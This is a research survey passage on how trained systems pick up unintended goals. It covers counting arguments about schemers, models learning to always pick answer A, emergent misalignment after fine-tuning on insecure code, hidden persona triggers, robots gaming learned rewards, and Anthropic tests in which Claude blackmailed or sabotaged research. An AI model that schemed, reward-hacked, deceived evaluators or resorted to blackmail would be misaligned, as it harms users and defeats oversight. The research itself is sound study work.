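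This makes counting workable in principle, but it does not settle whether a trained model is likely to be a schemer. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify the intended goal, while a schemer's goal can be anything and so takes none. If the extra planning that scheming requires takes 10 bits, schemers outnumber the other models by about 1,000 to one. If it takes 30 bits, the other models outnumber schemers by the same factor.

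Nobody has measured these demands on the model. One commenter argued that a very capable model would need the planning ability anyway, so needing it should not count against scheming. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have a separate place that could hold any goal. They also argue that networks are biased against long chains of reasoning and sudden changes of behaviour, both of which scheming would seem to need.

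Every count of this kind needs a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each set of solutions gets. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If someone draws a random line across a circle, the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside depends on how they choose the line. The probability is 1/3 if they join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

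A commenter objected that desirable goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any measure. The author replied that this was just another counting argument, applied to measures instead of goals.

Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals needs a measure, and Belrose and Pope's low estimate depends on one too. The success of neural networks shows that training gives a lot of weight to solutions that extend a pattern beyond the training data, but not how it weighs two solutions that both do so. The CoinRun agent, for example, generalised very well to new levels, but with the wrong goal.

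The discussion of the essay also covered the CoinRun agent trained with the coin moved in 2% of levels. Astronomically many strange rules would have fitted those levels, yet the agent learned approximately the intended one. Together, the two CoinRun results suggest a measure that favours simple rules, since the agent learned a simple rule both times and a wrong one only when the rewards allowed it. The results provide little evidence about scheming, which is far beyond such an agent's abilities.

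Counting colour channels did not reliably predict the agents' choices, even in the small mazes. Counting the channels that show a yellow line predicts an even split between red and green, which is roughly what happened on black backgrounds. But the same method predicts no split for agents trained on a red line, when in fact they split evenly between the yellow line and the red gem.

### Predicting goals from training history

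Researchers can estimate a measure from many trained agents instead of assuming one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned one target and others learned two in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never had to choose between.

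The agents' choices were surprisingly predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the agent's choices. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairs that weren't used to calculate them.

Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did, the opposite of what the original maze experiment seemed to show. The two experiments used different objects, mazes and training, so neither supports a general rule about agents.

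Agents also kept some of their attraction to the first target after learning a second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which each feature has a value. Training on a target raises the values of its features until they add up to a fixed level, with more noticeable features gaining more.

Suppose training raises the combined value of the target's shape and colour to 1, and shape gains four times as much as colour. An agent that first learns to reach a red cross values "cross" at 0.8 and "red" at 0.2. If it then learns to reach a red ring, "red" already supplies 0.2, so training adds only 0.64 to "ring" and 0.16 to "red". The red ring is now worth 1, but the red cross is worth 1.16. The agent would slightly prefer its old target, although its latest training didn't reward crosses.

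The full model, which had 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents, predicted their choices better than the alternatives the researchers tried. A version fitted only to agents with one target also predicted the choices of agents with two. But the researchers trained each agent with only one seed, so the experiment can't show how much an agent's preferences depend on the seed.

### When the answer is always A

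Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a language-model version of the coin experiment in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions in which A was always correct. They used GRPO to train models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 1,266 of these questions, with up to three seeds per model. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

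On new questions with the correct answer in random positions, many models mostly chose A. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about chance level. When the correct answers had been in random positions during training, the same model got about 67% right. A Llama model with eight billion parameters got 31% right without random positions in training and 82% with them.

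The two goals earned different rewards for these models, because always choosing A gets full reward and trying to solve the problems leads to some mistakes. Weaker models make more mistakes and so gain more by switching, which may help explain why the larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. This can't be the only factor, since the Llama model switched even though it was fairly good at solving the problems.

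Like the CoinRun agent, some models kept their abilities. One worked out correctly that the answer was 2, which was option D, and then chose A. The table shows how often models chose a wrong option although a judge, also a language model, found that their reasoning supported the right answer:

| Model | Trained with random positions | Trained with A always correct | After further training with random positions |
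|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 2% | 29% | 11% |

The judge may be too lenient. A stricter check for the correct number in the reasoning gave 19% instead of 66% for the three-billion-parameter Qwen model.

These results confirm the main finding from the mazes, that a correct reward can produce a capable system with the wrong goal. The strength of the preference for A also differed between runs of the same model, which confirms that the outcome can vary with the seed. With so few seeds, the experiment could not have found behaviours as rare as those in the 512 maze agents. The models answered only single questions, so it is not yet known whether language-model agents behave the same way in long tasks.

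The evidence is more mixed on whether further training can repair a wrongly learned goal. In CoinRun, moving a few coins from the start of training prevented most of the problem. Mishra and colleagues moved the correct answer only after their models had learned to choose A, then trained them for 200 more steps. Some recovered almost completely, but two of the three runs of the smaller Qwen model in the table still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions about other subjects. As in Brown and Young's mazes, an earlier goal could persist after training on a new one.

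## Why do language models sometimes learn more than their training asked?

The models that learned to choose A applied an unintended rule to questions similar to those in their training. A language model can also learn a rule that applies to questions very different from its training examples. Suppose developers fine-tune a chatbot on thousands of medical questions, each with a harmful answer. The rules "give bad medical advice" and "behave badly everywhere" both fit these examples, and the tie is untested because the examples include no questions about other subjects.

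Supervised fine-tuning of this kind involves no reward model and no exploration. If the examples fit both rules equally well, only inductive bias, including the effect of earlier training, can determine which one the model learns.

### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model can learn the broad rule, in an experiment described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, which the users had not asked for, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

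Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. When the team fine-tuned the model on secure answers to the same requests, it did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause this. They then kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a good reason, such as teaching a computer security course. These models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests either. Only the requests had changed, so the difference had to come from them. Betley and colleagues suggested that a good reason makes the insecure answers consistent with an assistant that is not malicious.

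The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a set of 48. A second language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) write in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

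Training examples don't have to be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it with answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Answers that expressed popular tastes had no such effect. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned after training on odd tastes. So the model can't always be simply extending harm from one topic to all the others.

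### Forcing the narrow lesson

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated whether a model can learn the narrow rule at all. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice and then tried two ways to limit the damage:

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
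|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other topics | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a KL penalty on other topics | Up to 65% | 0% |

Mixing good examples in with the bad ones was a poor remedy. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad, even though the rest contradicted the rule "behave badly everywhere". When there were enough good examples to prevent the broad misbehaviour, the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice either.

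The KL penalty worked much better. It kept the model's predictions on other topics close to those of the original chat model while allowing its medical answers to change. The network can therefore represent the narrow rule, but ordinary training doesn't arrive at it.

With a weaker penalty, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but the broad misbehaviour appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning. The model had learned the general rule, but too weakly for it to show in its answers. With a strong penalty, scaling up the changes did not produce the misbehaviour.

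The researchers also made narrow models by training repeatedly on a handful of examples, only about four in one set-up. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that a KL penalty reduced general misalignment by about 95%. But the penalty also kept models from learning the harder versions of a harmless task that conflicted with what they already knew.

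### Efficiency and stability

To find out why training prefers the general solution, Soligo and colleagues trained three matched pairs of narrow and general models. For each model, they froze the network and trained a small addition to it. The simplest was a vector of 5,120 numbers added to the network's internal activity at layer 24 of 48. The other two were low-rank adapters, which change a layer's weights by the product of two thin matrices. Because these additions are separate from the network, researchers can enlarge, shrink or disturb them.

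Efficiency here means a low training loss for a given size of change. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each piece of the training answers. The researchers scaled each addition to a range of sizes and measured the loss at each size. The narrow solutions typically had to be larger to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the general solutions.

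Stability means that the loss rises little when something disturbs the solution. The researchers replaced each addition x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is random noise at a right angle to x. With noise of the same length as x and ε = 0.6, the result keeps 80% of the original and adds 60% of the noise, while its total length stays the same. The loss of the narrow solutions rose faster in all three set-ups.

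They then removed the KL penalty from models that had already learned the narrow solution and continued training them on the medical examples. Both the vector and the adapters moved back to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned. Further training could evidently still improve on the narrow solution. In the two-weight model discussed earlier, by contrast, any weights that fit the data stay where they are.

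The general solution was also about twice as far from the original chat model in KL divergence, on both medical and other questions. Training therefore favoured a smaller change to the network even though it changed behaviour more. *RL's Razor* describes a different principle, that reinforcement learning favours solutions that stay close to the starting policy in KL divergence.

### Is it a true tie?

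If the general solution reaches a lower loss on the training examples than the narrow one, the two are not exactly tied. When the researchers shared these results online, one reader was surprised that a model that is evil everywhere would be better at giving bad medical advice than one that is evil only about medicine. One of the researchers replied that a narrow model needs a filter to recognise medical questions, and that the filter's mistakes increase the loss sharply.

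Suppose the general rule gives every harmful training answer a probability of 90%. The narrow rule gives the harmful answer 95% when it classifies the question as medical, but it misclassifies 3% of the questions and gives the harmful answers to those only 1%. The narrow rule has the higher average probability, at 92.2%, but its loss is also higher, at 0.188 compared with 0.105 for the general rule. Most of that loss comes from the few questions it misclassifies.

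The reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and could treat doubtful cases as medical. Another participant answered that even slight doubt makes a difference. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, so a narrow model, which gives bad advice only on medical questions, has to hedge if it is only 95% sure that the question is medical, while a model that always gives bad advice does not. If this is right, narrow models should give harmful answers less confidently when a question seems less medical. The participant proposed testing this, but the discussion contains no results.

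Even a tiny difference could matter. If the general rule gives each of 6,000 training answers 1.01 times the probability that the narrow rule does, it makes the whole dataset nearly 10^26 times as probable. A developer would hardly notice the resulting 0.01 difference in average loss.

Another objection was that the comparison is uneven, because the narrow solution came from training with an extra penalty, which usually raises the training loss whatever its purpose. The higher loss is therefore weak evidence that the examples favour the general rule. The model's return to the general solution is better evidence, because that stage of training had no penalty.

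In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for an exception. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with 29 learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time, hoping to find a run with equal or lower training loss but better behaviour on other topics. On 24 questions, some runs with lower loss seemed to behave better by 16 or 17 points out of 100. But with at least 200 questions, the largest such advantage shrank to five points or less, and they concluded that no schedule had found a meaningfully different solution.

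Across these schedules, runs with lower loss generally behaved worse on other topics. More effective training could strengthen the medical or financial habit and its side effects together, so this doesn't prove that broad misalignment lowers the loss. Schedules also change only the path training takes, and the search covered a single model and dataset. The results suggest that ordinary training does not easily reach a narrow solution, but they don't show whether one with equally low loss exists.

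With a perfect filter, the filtered rule would fit the data exactly as well as the general rule. But a network probably doesn't learn the two equally well in limited training, where the examples seem to give the general rule a small advantage. That advantage exists only because the filter is hard to learn, so it depends on the network's inductive bias. Image classifiers similarly tend to rely on features that are easy to extract. The general rule also takes fewer bits to specify because it has no filter, which would favour it in some counting arguments.

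### Where a general "bad" comes from

The filter explains why a rule with no exceptions is easier to learn than one with a condition but, as another reader pointed out, not why insecure code, bad medical advice and praise for dictators should belong to the same rule. One suggested answer was that they often appear together in the text that models learn from. A stereotypical villain does many bad things, so a general idea of villainy helps a model predict the next word.

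Soligo and colleagues found some support for a link to pretraining. For the same size of change, the general solution altered the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did, which suggests that the general solution uses a concept that already strongly influences the model's predictions. But in a 2025 talk about the work, they said they had done no pretraining experiments and had not tested whether their measures could predict how a model will generalise.

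Other researchers have looked for this concept inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that researchers can strengthen or weaken to make a model more or less misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to such features and found many stories about villains and domination, though a document that matches a feature did not necessarily create it.

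*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) changed the pretraining itself, using small models and artificial tasks. When pretraining contained more examples of the misaligned behaviour, the effects of narrow training on a hard task spread further to other tasks. The ratio of the effect on other tasks to the effect on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. This is more direct evidence that pretraining matters, although the artificial tasks are very different from human stories.

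Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf found directions inside a model that were associated with reckless and cautious speakers. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones had no effect. But blocking Nadaf's directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the method did not separate that behaviour from the broader misalignment. The model had already received instruction training, so the directions may not come from pretraining alone.

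Fine-tuning on harmful examples affects answers to some prompts more than others, so "behave badly everywhere" also overstates how far the behaviour spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts from real users and measured how far each was from the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to receive more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

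In the same study, rewriting advice as code and code as advice, without changing the content, reduced misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. The researchers also compared the internal directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in different models. The directions were similar for medical and financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical), but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Soligo and colleagues had reported similarities above 0.8 between models trained on different datasets. A single concept of evil may therefore explain how misbehaviour spreads between kinds of advice, but it is a weaker explanation for code.

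### Lessons with a hidden condition

Many other rules fall between the narrow rule and the fully general one, and these apply only in some contexts. Extra examples can rule out the fully general rule and still leave several of the intermediate ones tied.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. That rose to 25.0% when it was told to fill in a template that looked like Python code. The helpful conversations were inconsistent with "behave badly everywhere", but not with "behave badly whenever the conversation looks like code".

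In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It had apparently learned to give misaligned answers under a much looser condition than "the user wants a fish recipe".

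The educational control had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that was requested for educational reasons gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers worded the questions like the educational requests, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. The rate for GPT-4o in the same test was 0.3%, so the effect of the stated reason may vary between models.

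### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

The educational control suggests that developers can change what a model learns from its training examples without changing the answers in them. Inoculation prompting does this by requesting the unwanted behaviour during training and dropping the request afterwards. Tan and colleagues put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. Emergent misalignment fell sharply in models trained on insecure code, cheating on tasks or odd tastes. The models still showed the specific behaviour they were trained on when the instruction was absent, so the method produced much the same narrow result as the KL penalty.

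In a simpler demonstration, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on them without any instruction learned both habits. When training included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the answers more probable. When a softmax model learns to imitate an answer it gives with probability p, training raises that answer's score at a rate of 1 − p. If the instruction raises the probability of an insecure answer from 1% to 80%, the rate falls from 0.99 to 0.20, which puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

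Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a similar test with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals. For insecure code, instructions that described the bad behaviour helped, but a similar instruction that did not mention it had no such benefit.

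Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to another case in which training did not distinguish between two behaviours. They trained a small model on mathematics problems in which a user proposed a solution, and the model praised the user and agreed. The user was always right, so the examples fitted both "agree with correct solutions" and "agree with the user". The trained model often agreed with wrong solutions too, but it did so less often when the training prompts had stated that the user was correct.

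In four of the five cases, instructions that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat on programming tasks, but some reduced cheating after training. The method is also sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

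Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can also leave a hidden condition. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples that led it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question contained a certain formatting instruction. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then inoculated ten models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared without the added instruction but returned nearly every time it was present.

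Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back fairly often. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, though the models differed only in random seed. The training examples did not determine how similar an instruction had to be to trigger the behaviour, so this varied from run to run.

### What reasons add

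An explanation can provide evidence about the intended lesson that the answer alone does not. The cleanest comparisons keep the answers identical, as in Tan and colleagues' experiments, where training on the same insecure code led to broad misalignment with one instruction and very little with another.

Nadaf examined the first training step on identical insecure code, with and without an educational reason. On 69% of 75 groups of test prompts, the step pushed the model further towards misaligned answers when the reason was missing. The difference was only about 7% of the push common to both versions, and after 375 steps it was no longer visible in the model's answers. Models trained without a reason gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained with one. The protective effect of an educational reason in GPT-4o therefore may not carry over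 to smaller models.

Including reasons in training examples can also broaden a lesson that a model would otherwise learn too narrowly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the AI company Anthropic that tempt a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also tended to discuss its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

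The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of examples, but the wording of its replies differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons. The researchers got similar results from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user, not the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. A final rewrite brought the advice closer to the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The trained model gave in to temptation about 1% of the time with this rewrite and 19% of the time without it.

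Training on examples of good behaviour generalised much less readily here than training on bad medical advice did in Soligo and colleagues' experiments. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on habits from pretraining in situations that its safety training does not cover. For an AI facing a dramatic temptation, those habits may come partly from science fiction. In support of this, they found that training on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories did not depict the test situations.

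## What do robots do with the choices people leave open?

When training examples leave a choice open, a language model's earlier training often determines what it does. Robot engineers sometimes make such a choice themselves, with an explicit rule.

### Spare joints

It takes six numbers to describe where a robot's hand is and which way it points, so an arm with seven joints can usually hold the same pose with its elbow in many different places. Haviland and Corke (2022), in *Manipulator Differential Kinematics*, explain a standard rule for controlling such an arm:

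q̇ = J⁺ẋ + (I − J⁺J)z.

Here q̇ lists the joint speeds, and ẋ is the velocity the engineer wants for the hand. The Jacobian matrix J converts joint speeds into hand velocity, so ẋ = Jq̇. With a spare joint, many q̇ produce the same ẋ. The first term, J⁺ẋ, is the one with the smallest sum of squared joint speeds.

The vector z is any extra joint motion the engineer wants, such as one that raises the elbow, and I − J⁺J removes the part of z that would move the hand. *Adaptive Vision-Based Control of Redundant Robots with Null-Space Interaction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) defines J⁺ as Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹, so JJ⁺ is the identity matrix I. Then J(I − J⁺J) = J − J = 0, so the second term does not change the hand's motion, whatever z is.

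Suppose two joints turn about the same axis and must turn one unit in total. J is the row (1, 1), and any split between the joints works. With z = 0, the rule gives each joint half. Gradient descent from zero gave the same answer in the two-weight model, where the data also fixed only a sum. With z = (−½, 0), the second term adds (−¼, ¼), so the first joint turns ¼ and the second ¾.

The engineer can reach the same split by making motion of the first joint three times as costly. If the first joint turns a units, the cost is 3a² + (1 − a)², which is smallest at a = ¼. An even split costs 1, and this one costs 0.75. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022) gives the general formula, which replaces J⁺ with

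W⁻¹Jᵀ(JW⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹,

where W holds the costs. Common choices for W are the identity matrix, which treats all joints alike, and the arm's mass matrix, which accounts for how hard each part is to move.

Under the rule, the robot pursues the engineer's secondary wish only as far as doing so doesn't disturb the hand.

### Choosing a gait

A target speed also leaves a legged robot's gait open. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation with a reward for matching a target speed, a bonus for staying on its feet and a penalty for using mechanical energy. The reward did not specify a gait. The robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce in something like a gallop at 1.5.

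To find out why, the researchers programmed all three gaits into a conventional controller and measured how much energy each used per metre. Each gait was efficient only at certain speeds, and each learned policy used the gait that took the least energy at its speed. The same gaits appeared when the researchers transferred the policies to a physical robot. In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) also got a robot to walk at low speeds and trot at higher ones by adding an energy term, without rewarding either gait.

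An energy penalty is a less strict tie-breaker than the rule for spare joints, because the learner adds it to the reward for speed and can give up some of that reward to save energy. If the penalty is too large, the robot may earn more total reward by moving too slowly. The penalty also does not guarantee that training finds the gait that uses the least energy. When Fu and colleagues trained a single policy on all the target speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds although this wasted energy. They obtained all three gaits in one policy by first training separate policies and then using them to teach a single network.

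Engineers can also reward a robot for imitating natural motion, such as a recording of an animal. Fu and colleagues point out that the resulting gait looks realistic but may not save energy on a robot with a different body. Rewarding imitation and penalising energy use could therefore produce different gaits at the same speed, and an overseer who judged only speed would rate both equally.

### The hand in front of the camera

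When people's judgments supply the reward, a choice can stay open without anyone noticing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of short clips. OpenAI's post about this work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that one simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. It also describes a robot that was meant to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object.

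This is an early example of an unseen tie, which Lang and colleagues later formalised. From the camera's angle, a real grasp and a fake one looked alike, so the evaluators had no basis for rating them differently. Placing a hand in front of an object is also easier than gripping it, so exploration may well have favoured the fake. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

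### Accurate reward models, poor robots

A better view would not have helped in the experiments in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022). The three main tasks were all simulated. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its fingertip to a target. In another task, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm.

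A known reward function supplied the preferences, so the researchers could check the results against it. They generated 324 trajectories by mixing an expert's actions with varying amounts of random ones, and labelled every possible pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They then trained a reward model on these comparisons and a policy on the reward model:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
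|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Weak reinforcement learning can't explain these failures, because the reward models scored the bad policies higher. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124. Under the true reward, they scored −27 and 129, respectively.

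The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it, because the reward model had learned to use the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. Suppose positions in front of the mouth count as negative. The signed difference there equals minus the distance, so either one, used as the reward, rises from −20 to −5 as the spoon moves from 20 cm away to 5 cm away. But 10 cm behind the mouth, the signed difference is +10, while minus the distance is −10. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, so very few comparisons could reveal the mistake.

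Here the two reward functions were tied almost entirely because nothing had tested the difference between them. The reward model broke the tie by extrapolating, and the robot did what the model scored highest. In the CoinRun experiment, by contrast, the reward was correct throughout, but the agent learned the wrong goal.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Its reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it also gave a small bonus for turning fast, because speed and reward were slightly correlated in the data. A bonus of 0.01 points per unit of speed adds only 0.05 points at a speed of 5, but 10 points at a speed of 1,000. Reinforcement learning pushed the arm to speeds far outside the training data, where the bonus outweighed the rest of the reward.

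### Which causes matter

Tien and colleagues varied the training conditions to find out what made such mistakes more likely. With more data, success in the feeding task rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with 52,326, but success in the scratching task rose only from 0% to 1.3%.

Irrelevant inputs were a major cause of poor performance in Reacher. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the force of the movement, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. The robot did better as the researchers removed more of these inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the signed difference that misled the model also contained the distance it needed.

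Larger reward models did not reliably help either. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (a reward-function distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the situations the robots encountered during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

Mistakes in the preferences sharply reduced the robots' performance, even though test accuracy stayed high. The researchers simulated people who sometimes chose the worse trajectory, gave less weight to early events or skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. The simulated people who made random mistakes, mostly in close cases, mislabelled less than 3% of the comparisons.

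The robot also failed when the reward model lacked relevant information. In a separate set of feeding runs, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model received data about the food, and 4.0% when it did not. Without those data, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed the data.

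The robot still failed at the scratching task after the researchers provided more data, a larger network, perfect preferences and all the relevant inputs. In a proper scratch, the tool touches the right place, has moved since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model apparently did not learn to combine these conditions. Performance improved greatly when the researchers gave it a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

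Two obvious remedies failed. Tien and colleagues trained a network to estimate how far the robot's behaviour had moved from the reward model's training data, and penalised the robot according to that estimate. Performance got even worse, apparently because the policy could exploit errors in the penalty too. They also collected new comparisons from the current policy 50 times during training, which should have brought in the revealing cases, but performance remained poor. They describe this second test as preliminary, and it does not show whether more new comparisons, or better chosen ones, would have worked.

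Not every task has this problem. In a running task whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, reward models trained on the larger datasets roughly agreed with the true reward. A formula generated all these preferences, so the experiments can't show how often real people's comparisons would lead to the same mistakes.

People can supply some of the missing information by explaining their choices. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a reward model learned from people's stated reasons as well as their preferences and relied much less on irrelevant features. A patient who says that the food should reach the mouth gives the robot more information than one who only picks the better trajectory.

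### Still water

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) isolates the same problem in a small benchmark of six grid-world tasks, with no physical robots, in which a misleading cue accompanies the goal. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms down when it stops. If the agent always walks straight to the goal and stops there, the reward model can't distinguish a preference for reaching the goal from a preference for still water. An agent that learns to seek still water can stop anywhere, whether or not it has reached the goal.

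In the other tasks, the goal was usually in the same position or had the same colour during training. For example, most of the keys the agent had to fetch were yellow, but at test time they could be any colour.

The proposed remedy selects the trajectories whose ranking would give the reward model the most information, then uses people's comparisons to rank them all from best to worst, with equally good ones tied. Placing a new trajectory among 99 others takes only about seven comparisons, and its position then implies how it compares with all 99.

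In a version of the water task with lava to avoid, the average return over five seeds was 17.7 with this method and 8.7 with standard preference learning. The method had the highest average in five of the six tasks, although Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence not particularly strong. They report that the methods differed mainly in how many of the five runs learned the wrong goal. Standard training learned the right goal with some seeds and the wrong one with others.

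### Indifference or neglect?

The feeding robot lacked data about the space behind the patient's head, but a robot that learns from demonstrations can have plenty of data about a feature and still be unable to interpret it. As in the earlier example of the coffee cup and the laptop, a distance may vary widely either because the demonstrator doesn't care about it or because they neglected it.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues developed a system that looks for neglected features and asks about them. It first calculates the variance of each feature, such as the cup's distance from the laptop, across the demonstrations. A person who pays attention to a feature tends to keep it fairly constant.

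Some features normally vary more than others, so the system compares each feature's variance with simulations in which artificial demonstrators optimise some features and ignore others. These show how much each feature typically varies when it is optimised and when it is ignored. Suppose the distance to the laptop has a standard deviation of 5 cm when people attend to it and 20 cm when they don't. If ten demonstrations have a standard deviation of 10 cm, people who ignore the distance are about 80 times as likely to produce that result as people who attend to it, assuming distances are normally distributed.

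The system also asks a language model, GPT-5.2, to identify the features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and drops the rest. It then calculates a probability for every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set. With four features, there are 16 possible sets.

Finally, the robot names the flagged feature, says it is uncertain how to handle it, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When the system learns the reward, it treats the original demonstrations as weak evidence about the flagged feature and the new ones as strong evidence. For the other features, it does the reverse.

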